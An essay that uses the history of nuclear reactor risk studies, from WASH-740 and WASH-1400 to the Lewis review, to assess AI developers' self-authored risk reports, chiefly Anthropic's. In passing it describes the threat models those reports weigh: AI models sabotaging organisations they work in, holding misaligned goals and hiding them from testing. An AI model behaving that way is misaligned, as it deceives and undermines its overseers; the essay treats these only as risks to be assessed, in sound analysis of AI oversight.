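# What the history of reactor risk studies teaches about AI companies' own risk estimates

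## Background to reactor risk studies and AI risk reports

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for calculating how often a complicated system will have accidents, and how bad they will be, from the failure rates of its parts. A team working for the US government completed the first full PRA of nuclear power plants in 1975, to estimate the odds of an accident that no large plant had yet suffered. Regulators and reactor owners have produced many more PRAs since, and enough has gone wrong at reactors to check the estimates against events.

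Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now publish related estimates. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issues risk reports on how far its own systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging an organisation that relies on them or helping someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can estimate these risks by counting past catastrophes, and reactor engineers had much the same problem fifty years ago. The record of their estimates is therefore relevant to how much readers can trust the AI companies' ratings.

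### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, an emergency shutdown called a scram. The core keeps producing heat afterward because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. In a large plant with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 the next day.

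Water has to carry this decay heat away. If the water leaks out or the pumps stop for long enough, the remaining water boils off and leaves the fuel uncovered. The metal tubes around the fuel then react with steam, which adds more heat and produces hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. Core damage, called core melt in older texts, is the general term for an accident in which the fuel overheats and breaks down. It can harm people outside the plant only if radioactive material also gets through the steel vessel that holds the core and out of the containment, the thick-walled building around the vessel.

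### From containment to probability

For its first two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, based its case for safety on plant design rather than on numerical estimates of risk. Designers built each plant with wide margins to survive every accident on a fixed list, and placed several barriers between the fuel and the public. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how this approach came under strain. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975.

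The safety argument depended mostly on the containment. If the containment would hold in every case, even the worst accident had no consequences for the public, and its probability hardly mattered. In 1966 the AEC's advisers, reviewing large reactors proposed for Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core of that size might have enough energy to melt through the vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten mass would keep going all the way to China.

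Some of the advisers wanted stronger containments and different kinds of safety systems. General Electric, the vendor of the Dresden reactor, proposed instead to add so much redundancy to the emergency cooling system that the core would not melt, and to design the containment on the assumption that the cooling worked. Clifford Beck, a technical adviser on the AEC's regulatory staff, objected that the company was undervaluing independent lines of defence. The AEC declined to trade containment for cooling outright, but its rules moved in that direction. A 1965 draft of its general design criteria, which had about two dozen criteria, required the containment to survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft had 70 criteria. It required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure, and it required redundancy in electric power, core cooling and other active systems.

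Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory at the time, saw that reactor designers could no longer call a disaster impossible. They had to argue that one was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe.

The AEC had no number it could defend to support such a claim. In 1957, after polling experts, it had put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per year for each reactor, while conceding that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". In the mid-1960s, a contractor used the little operating data that existed and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second attempt produced figures between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion. The regulatory staff judged both results useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

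By the end of the decade the staff had nonetheless written down an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident of any kind, and one in ten million for any single way such an accident could happen. Wellock points out that it would take generations of operating experience to confirm figures like these. A hundred reactors would have to run for 100,000 years to accumulate ten million years of operation. Regulators would therefore have to calculate a plant's accident risk to know whether it met the goal.

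### How a PRA builds up a frequency

Because there is no record of the accident itself, the calculation breaks it into smaller events that have been recorded. In 1972 nobody had statistics on melted cores in large power plants, but there were some data on leaking pipes, stuck valves and pumps that failed to start.

Take a small break in a cooling pipe, with invented round numbers. Suppose such a break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. An emergency pump should then inject water, and suppose it fails one time in 100 when the plant calls on it. If it does fail, the operators can lower the pressure and use a second cooling system, which fails one time in 50. Core damage requires all three failures, so:

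0.001 per reactor-year × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per reactor-year

That is once in five million reactor-years. The first figure is a frequency, in events per year. The other two are probabilities of failure per demand, so the product is also a frequency.

An event tree diagrams this chain. It starts from the first failure and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, until every branch ends in either a safe core or a damaged one. To estimate the pump's failure rate of one in 100, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the bad outcome ("the pump delivers no water") and works backward to everything that could cause it. If any single cause is enough, the total is approximately the sum of the causes' small probabilities, so 0.004 for a fault in the pump itself, 0.003 for a stuck valve and 0.003 for a loss of electric power give 0.01. If several causes have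 to coincide, the analyst multiplies their probabilities instead. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, and the 1975 study's main technical novelty was combining them with event trees.

Multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. If both draw on the same electrical supply, a power loss, which has a 0.003 chance of happening, disables the pump and its backup together. The frequency of core damage then rises from 2 in ten million to about 3 in a million, roughly sixteen times higher, although no individual part has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common cause failure. They were already worried about such failures by 1969, and by then a shared defect at a reactor in West Germany had disabled the relays that were supposed to trigger the shutdown.

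A full study analyzes many such chains and adds up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The total is the core damage frequency. A chain that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however likely it is, which analysts call the problem of completeness. Later stages of the calculation follow the radioactive material out of the containment and estimate deaths, illness and property damage. The 1975 study's draft estimated about one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 170 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

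### Chronology, 1957 to 2011

The entries up to 1979 draw mainly on Wellock's article and on the NRC's web history *The Reactor Safety Study*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Brookhaven National Laboratory completes WASH-740, a study of the worst case: a large accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. |
| 1975 | The NRC publishes the final version of WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of MIT leads it. It is the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. |
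| 1978 | An outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which the NRC had set up the year before, delivers its review of WASH-1400, known as the Lewis report. |
| January 1979 | The NRC accepts the Lewis report, disavows the executive summary of WASH-1400 and tells its staff to use PRA with caution. |
| March 1979 | A small loss of coolant, made worse by operator error, melts part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. |
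| 1980s | Reactor owners commission PRAs of their own plants, among them Zion in Illinois (1981) and Indian Point (1982). In 1988 the NRC asks every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. |
| 1990 | The NRC publishes NUREG-1150, a new PRA covering five plants. |
| 1995 onward | An NRC policy statement calls for wider use of PRA wherever methods and data support it. The practice takes the name risk-informed regulation. |
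| 2011 | An earthquake and tsunami cut outside power and most backup power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melt. |

### Safety frameworks and Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike the reactor studies, AI risk reports grew out of voluntary company policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. A framework sets out which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will put in place if it finds them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) credits the original proposal to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the policies share, including conditions for halting development and schedules for testing, and adds that each company manages risk in its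 own way.

Anthropic adopted its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and added a requirement to publish risk reports in the third version, in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a report every three to six months that covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report is organised by threat model, which is a description of how an AI system could lead to catastrophe. For each threat model, the company presents its evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, describes its safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. It must also say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy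 uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, giving threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run, written before such reports were required. It assessed only the risk that a model would, of its own accord and against its developers' intentions, take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. ItCovered mainly Claude Opus 4 as Anthropic was using it in the summer of 2025, and found the risk very low but not completely negligible. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report instead because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not arguing that Anthropic had met a level fixed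 in advance.

Two reports followed in February 2026. The narrower one was the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published to keep its promise to assess every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5. The report relies on four claims: the company's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals; testing found no sign of such goals; the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that testing; and limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards in place. The report again judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

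The broader one, Anthropic's first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), took in all of the company's models and four threat models.

| Threat model | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with powerful access inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power or to bring on other AI dangers | Very low |
| Help for individuals or small groups in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
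| Help for better-resourced teams in making novel weapons of these kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In April Anthropic issued a separate document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The second company-wide report came out on 14 August and describes the situation as of 15 July. According to the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report runs to 186 pages and has three threat models, one fewer than February's: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also covers Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released.

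Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings. Its rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic gave recent incidents in cybersecurity testing as the reason, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Anthropic also found a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons that was already open in February, and now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of the "very low" it had published. Two months later, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of one part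 of the report. Under the policy's timetable, the next company-wide report is due by mid-February 2027.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others publish

OpenAI's best-known ratings describe what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

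A rating like this is closer to a statement of how much radioactive material a reactor holds than to an estimate of how often its core will melt. It describes the hazard without accounting for how well the safeguards work, whereas Anthropic's ratings are meant to describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework partly provides the second kind of assessment. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and unlike Anthropic's policy it puts figures on severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for every category except manipulation. However,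 for each of those three categories, the framework sets out three tiers that are again defined by capability. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also produces Safety and Security Model Reports for its most capable models, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a commitment to consider at least every six months whether they need updating.

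More recently, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

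Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company published a separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against these levels when it released the model in November 2025. Meta and xAI issued their own frameworks in 2025.

### Ratings in words

Most of these ratings are expressed in words rather than probabilities. WASH-1400 estimated how many thousand reactor-years would pass per core melt, a figure that critics could recalculate and experience could eventually contradict. None of the four overall ratings in Anthropic's February report includes a frequency or percentage. The report does use a number to define the sabotage that concerns Anthropic, which is sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. But that number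 is a threshold for severity, and the report describes the likelihood of such sabotage only as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a PRA in its form. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through its argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular ones. The risk from each part is the product of the probability that the problem exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This is recognisably the same calculation as for the broken pipe. But the report states its headline claims in words. It says that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", that the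 expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. These phrases cannot be multiplied, so the overall rating of "low" depends on Anthropic's judgement of how they combine.

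## Who commissions and writes the estimate

A rating of this kind depends heavily on judgement, so readers need to know who made it and who commissioned it. Readers of the early reactor studies could find out only part of this. The AEC commissioned those studies while also promoting the nuclear industry, and much of the evidence about what it hoped to get from them was in internal papers.

### The unpublished update of WASH-740

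Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government agreed to pay part of the damages after a reactor accident, and the law capped what the industry could owe. Congress had asked for WASH-740, the worst-case study of the same year, to help it decide on the bill. The Act was due to expire in August 1967. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) traces the update of WASH-740 to a 1964 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. Chet Holifield, a committee member, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would revise the study before it sought an extension of the Act. AEC commissioner James Ramey said it would.

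Brookhaven National Laboratory again did the technical work, with ten scientists under Kenneth Downes, who had directed the 1957 study. A steering committee of AEC officials, led by Clifford Beck of the regulatory staff, advised them. David Okrent represented the AEC's panel of reactor safety advisers on the committee. At its first meeting, in August 1964, the committee agreed that the report should be as objective as possible. Members also didn't want it to be so pessimistic that it hurt public acceptance of nuclear power, or so optimistic that it looked like a whitewash. Some members expected less alarming results than in 1957, because engineers had seven more years of experience and better safety equipment.

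The estimates were much larger, mainly because reactors had grown. WASH-740 had assumed a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and the update assumed 1,000. Downes's team supposed that the core melted, the emergency systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. Radioactive material could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. One estimate put the deaths at 45,000, compared with 3,400 in 1957, and the team put the damage at $17 billion, compared with $7 billion. The team declined to estimate how likely such an accident was because it lacked the data and expertise. It also did not count any benefit from newer safety equipment, which Downes considered unproven, insignificant or potentially defective.

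These results left the AEC with a political problem. Coal interests were already asking why an industry that called its plants safe needed the government to insure them. If Brookhaven assumed that the containment worked, the estimated harm outside the plant would be so small that Price-Anderson would look unnecessary. If it assumed that the containment failed, the coal lobby and other opponents could quote the results. Stanley Szawlewicz, whose AEC division was responsible for developing civilian reactors, wanted the study to cover somewhat milder accidents instead. Okrent complained that his colleagues secretly hoped another group would supply optimistic probabilities.

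The steering committee never seriously considered Szawlewicz's proposal, and Brookhaven kept its assumptions. AEC officials had more influence over how the results would appear. Beck proposed a short report in general terms, without numerical estimates of the damage, which would be enough to support the extension of Price-Anderson. A second report, some months later, would contain the detailed calculations but not relate them to liability. Beck denied wanting to hide anything, since both reports would be public. Brookhaven's team had already decided to leave out deaths and injuries, which it thought too uncertain and too likely to provoke an emotional reaction. In December 1964, the team told the steering committee that the consequences would be forty to a hundred times worse than in WASH-740. In its draft the next month, it wrote that damages would be no smaller than in WASH-740 and could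 conceivably be "substantially greater". Walker calls this wording understated to the point of being misleading.

Beck then sent the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry organisation. He asked whether the drafts overlooked any important data, and whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or in summary. The committee objected to the assumptions about consequences and questioned the basis for the probabilities.

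The AEC published nothing. According to Wellock, it had hoped to put the damage figures in context with the probability estimates of the mid-1960s, but its staff judged those estimates useless. People outside the agency knew the update existed, but the AEC refused their requests to see it until 1973, when Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

### Why the AEC wanted WASH-1400

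One of those refusals led to WASH-1400. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the update, the AEC turned him down but promised an entirely new revision of WASH-740, this time with probabilities. In early 1971 the agency was considering assigning a few staff members and budgeting about $200,000. The regulatory staff were busy with licence applications and made no progress.

Then the AEC's position worsened. Critics of its double role thought it acted far more as a promoter than as a regulator. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency had to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The AEC had left the most severe accidents out of those reviews because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million, and the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify that decision. At hearings on emergency cooling that began in January 1972, opponents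 accused the AEC of stifling a witness from its own staff. Even members of the Joint Committee became interested in breaking up the agency.

The Joint Committee pressed the AEC to start the accident study, but the idea of asking for one came from Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the committee. He had recommended that it request a study of the probabilities and consequences of major accidents, and he later ran WASH-1400 from day to day. The Price-Anderson Act was again part of the reason for the study. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the committee that the agency had begun an "in-house study" to support its recommendations on extending or changing the Act. Hendrie (1979), by then chairman of the NRC, sent Congress a policy statement that quoted this description of the study's purpose.

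The AEC's own credibility was in doubt, so it looked for an outsider to lead the work and chose Rasmussen. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, met him in March 1972. Hanauer found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but troubling. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer wanted to try anyway, because a study of consequences alone would be another WASH-740.

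Wellock reconstructs the AEC leadership's hopes for the study from a notebook kept by Tom Murley, a staff member assigned to help Rasmussen. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought the study would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, the chairman, was optimistic that it would show existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Ramey, who remembered the trouble over the update, wanted no work on consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. In January 1973 he joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. The commissioners initially agreed to restrict the work on consequences.

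They approved the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave them a preview. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and the chance of a worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, at one in ten billion per year. Wellock describes this estimate as based more on judgement than on method, because Rasmussen had not yet done much fault-tree work. That September, after the WASH-740 update had become public, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that WASH-740's worst-case figures were "far from reality". He expected his own results to be fairly favourable to nuclear power.

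The 1974 draft supported his view of the consequences, which it estimated to be low, but not his view of the probability. It estimated one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, about sixty times more frequent than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. Even Rasmussen was surprised that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common cause failures. The AEC's hopes therefore did not determine the study's most important number.

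They had a clearer effect on the presentation. Ramey had added a section comparing reactors with cars, aircraft and other everyday dangers, and it became the executive summary, the part written for the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the formal title of WASH-1400, stated in this summary that accidents would do less harm than earlier studies had led people to believe. It said those studies had "deliberately maximized" their estimates, which was the kind of clear rejection of WASH-740 that Hollingsworth had wanted.

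### How independent the study was

The executive summary describes Rasmussen's leadership on its first page as "independent direction", but details four pages later qualify the phrase. Rasmussen was a consultant to the AEC, Levine had day-to-day responsibility, and the team worked mainly at AEC headquarters. About ten of the team's 60 members were AEC employees, and the rest came from national laboratories, private laboratories, universities and elsewhere. The work took 70 person-years over three years and cost about $4 million.

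A careful reader in 1975 could therefore tell that the AEC had housed the study, paid for it and supplied its manager, but not that a commissioner had tried to keep consequences out of it, or that the agency had approved its full scope only after a reassuring preview. Readers also couldn't know that Ramey had involved himself in staff assignments and hadn't let Rasmussen choose his own people for lower-level posts until May 1973.

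In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that had long criticised the AEC, revealed some of the study's internal workings in a critique that drew on two memoranda about quality assurance, the checks on whether manufacturers and owners build reactors properly. E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, had set out two approaches for the team's leaders. The team could look only for evidence that the checks worked (Approach A) or examine the defects that inspectors had found (Approach B). Gilbert preferred B, though he already had in mind the conclusion that AEC inspectors had found every major deficiency and the plants had corrected them. The drawback he saw was that inspection records consist mostly of failures, so an objective reader might wonder whether the whole story was much worse.

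The team drafted a long section on quality assurance and then left it out of the final report. Daniel Ford, the executive director of UCS, accused the team of deliberate dishonesty.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues investigated the accusation, questioned Gilbert and concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that it was without merit. They pointed out that the team had rejected the dishonest approach, and they called WASH-1400 as a whole a "conscientious and honest" effort. But they found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered Approach A, and wrote that this deserved strong disapproval. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, dissociated himself from this part of their report.

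The two explanations for the missing section do not match. The study team told the reviewers that the section was not relevant to the task it was written for. Gilbert told them that it was right to omit the section because opponents of nuclear power could have misused its findings, which he considered indisputable. His reasoning resembles Szawlewicz's in 1964. Neither episode shows any sign that anyone falsified a number. In both, officials who believed that reactors were safe worried about how readers would interpret accurate material, and the material was withheld.

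### Narrowness of the team

Lewis and colleagues also found a weakness that they did not attribute to anyone's motives. A group of physicians, geneticists and other specialists had advised the study on the harm radiation would do after an accident. One choice was how to project cancers from the sparse data on people who had received high doses, such as atomic bomb survivors.

In the absolute-risk model, a dose of radiation adds a certain number of cancers regardless of the usual rate in the population, while in the relative-risk model it multiplies that rate. Cancer becomes much more common with age, so in the relative-risk model the number of extra cases keeps rising as the exposed people grow older. The evidence was not enough to show which model was right, and the answer seemed to differ between types of cancer.

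WASH-1400 used the absolute-risk model. Applying the relative-risk model to every cancer would have multiplied the estimate by about 1.5 if the excess lasted 30 years after exposure, and by four if it lasted for life. After considering other disputes too, Lewis and colleagues judged that most informed opinion on cancers from low dose rates fell within five times the WASH-1400 values, and certainly within ten. They credited the team's members with full and honest efforts, but the team represented too little of the range of scholarly opinion, so it stated too narrow a range of uncertainty.

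A different sponsor might well have recruited the same specialists and got the same answer. A broader panel of radiation experts would not have kept Ramey from influencing the study's terms of reference. Disclosing who paid for a study alerts readers to possible bias, but not to which schools of thought are missing from the team.

### Who writes the AI reports

AI companies combine roles that were at least partly separate in the reactor studies. Anthropic commissions, drafts and approves its own risk reports. The closest reactor precedents are the studies that plant owners later paid for, such as those of Zion and Indian Point. The AEC's stake in WASH-1400 was its own authority and the growth of the nuclear industry, whereas Anthropic sells the models it assesses. A high risk rating would also make it harder for the company to argue that its models' benefits justify the risk.

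This arrangement is at least easy to see. The 2025 pilot report named its authors, and readers of the later reports know that the developer published them.

Anthropic has some internal checks on the authors. Its Stress-Testing Team looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave this team and METR all the text it had cut from the public version and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. It completed the main draft on 20 August 2025 and edited it further in response to the reviews. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic again made the redacted text available to the Stress-Testing Team, and also to its technical employees more broadly. Many people inside the company could therefore notice if the authors removed something merely because it was awkward. However, Okrent was in a similar position in 1964, and his complaint did not get the update published.

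Outsiders have seen some of this internal checking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic provided on one part of the February report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public sees less; for example, the report's table of contents identifies one appendix only as redacted.

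The company also sets the criteria for what to withhold. It cuts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that is commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In the second case, Anthropic is weighing commercial harm to itself against the public benefit, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

### The argument over developer authorship

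The main reason to let developers write these reports is that they know their own systems best. The February report has appendices on how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and on how it protects its models from theft. An outside author could describe such measures only with the company's help. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues observed that the reactor industry employed a very large fraction of the people in the country who were competent to review WASH-1400.

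Developers can also write an estimate faster than outsiders can. WASH-1400 took three years, which was tolerable because reactors run for decades with the same basic design. A three-year study of AI models would describe models their developer had long since replaced. Anthropic's August report came out a month after the date it describes.

Some evidence suggests that developer authors are willing to publish bad news. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the August report disclosed that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders probably could not have discovered this. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

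The same disclosure also counts against relying on the developer. This gap led Anthropic to revise its February rating. The staff who wrote that rating had all the access an outside author would have lacked, and they still did not account for the gap.

Another objection is that a company might leave things out of its own report. Mowshowitz's favourable view assumes that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst of what it knows, which a reader of the report cannot check. Rep. Casar's office (2026) had a similar problem when it wrote to Anthropic about security incidents. The company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents. Because Anthropic held the records, Casar had to ask the company for details. His follow-up letter listed questions that he said it had not fully answered, including what period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the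 company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

Drawing authors from a narrow group is a problem even if they are all candid. People who work at one AI company are likely to share assumptions about how its models behave and which failures deserve attention, much as the radiation specialists shared a view of cancer risk. The Stress-Testing Team is better placed to catch a concealed fact than an assumption that nearly everyone at Anthropic holds.

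On balance, the reactor history supports leaving much of the technical analysis to people with inside knowledge. The AEC mainly influenced what the studies covered, how they described their results and whether the public saw them. Those decisions require less inside knowledge, so someone other than the developer could make them. Anthropic currently makes these decisions itself, under a policy it can amend. Its commitment to publish is firmer than anything the AEC offered in 1964, when Ramey promised Holifield an updated study but said nothing about releasing it.

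## How probabilities are assigned and combined

Once a team has drawn its event and fault trees, it needs a probability for every branch and a rule for combining the probabilities. The WASH-1400 team took some probabilities from operating records and others from engineers' judgement. Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study in 1978 and mostly accepted these inputs, but they were much more critical of some of the ways the team had combined them.

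### Where the failure rates came from

By the time of the review, commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. This record put an upper limit on the frequency of core melts but could not show how far below that limit the true frequency was. Records of individual faults were more useful, but they were too short for many rare faults. The team therefore added failure rates for similar equipment outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues thought this was the best anyone could have done, and better than relying on nuclear experience alone.

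Borrowing data from other settings assumes that equipment will behave the same way in a reactor accident. A valve with a good record in ordinary service may never have had to work in the heat and steam that follow a broken pipe. Engineers had to judge whether the record still applied. The reviewers hoped that identifying such gaps in the data would encourage testing under extreme conditions.

The team also analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to a fleet of 100. One of the two, a boiling-water reactor, had a device that automatically stopped the pumps circulating water through the core. This cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed scram (emergency shutdown) by a factor of ten. Many other reactors had no such device in 1975, and some still lacked one when Lewis's group reported.

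Engineers supplied their own estimates where no usable record existed. Critics asked whether opinions belonged in the calculation. Lewis and colleagues replied that the study could have reached no numerical conclusions without them, and that experienced people's opinions can be accurate. They gave the example of horse racing, where the starting odds are only the pooled opinions of people who follow the sport, yet match the results closely over the long run.

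But those people see the outcome of every race. Engineers had seen plenty of valves fail, but they had never seen the steel vessel around a power reactor's core give way. The reviewers singled out that estimate for extra caution. They also pointed out that the judgements concerned single steps in an accident, not the probability of a core melt as a whole. For many of those steps, the team could consult people who knew that kind of event.

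The team represented nearly every uncertain rate with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn on a scale of powers of ten. It treats an estimate as equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Some of the data did not fit this curve at all, and some of the curves rested on only a few data points. Even so, Lewis and colleagues thought choosing the wrong curve would rarely distort a figure by more than a factor of two or three. They were more irritated by the labelling, which often left unclear whether the team had measured, modelled or guessed a probability. They called this "quite annoying to the reader".

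### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent core damage, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a batch of faulty relays or a mistake that a technician repeats on each one. The shared cause alone then gives:

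0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in a thousand demands

The shared cause makes the plant a thousand times more likely to lose all its protection, although each safeguard, tested separately, still fails once in 100 demands. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help. It would reduce the chance of all the safeguards failing independently to one in 100 million, but the shared cause would still disable all four once in a thousand demands. The owner would do better to find and remove the shared cause, or to add a safeguard that works on a different principle.

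The analyst therefore needs to know what fraction of failures are shared, but operating records are least helpful for estimating this. When individual safeguards rarely fail, the records may contain no case of three failing together.

### The control-rod calculation

WASH-1400 dealt with this gap with a method it called the square-root bounding model. Analysts calculated a failure probability twice, once with a model they considered too optimistic and once with one they considered too pessimistic. They multiplied the two answers and took the square root, which gives the geometric mean, the halfway point on a scale of powers of ten. For the three safeguards, the optimistic model would give one in a million and a model in which every failure is shared would give one in 100, so the geometric mean is one in 10,000.

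The method gives a sensible central estimate only if the truth follows a log-normal distribution and the two models lie equally far on either side of its centre. Lewis and colleagues pointed to a case where the team had no grounds for assuming either, its estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. Based on experience, a single rod had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing.

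| Method | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Optimistic model: the rods fail independently | One in a trillion |
| Pessimistic model: when one rod fails, all three fail in 1% of cases | One in a million |
| Geometric mean, used in WASH-1400 | One in a billion |
| Ordinary average of the two models | About one in two million |

The optimistic figure, which the reviewers called absurdly low, made the final answer a thousand times lower than the pessimistic one. With this method, an analyst can lower the result tenfold by making the optimistic model 100 times more optimistic, without any new evidence about control rods. An ordinary average would have given an answer about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and considered outside criticism of the method entirely justified.

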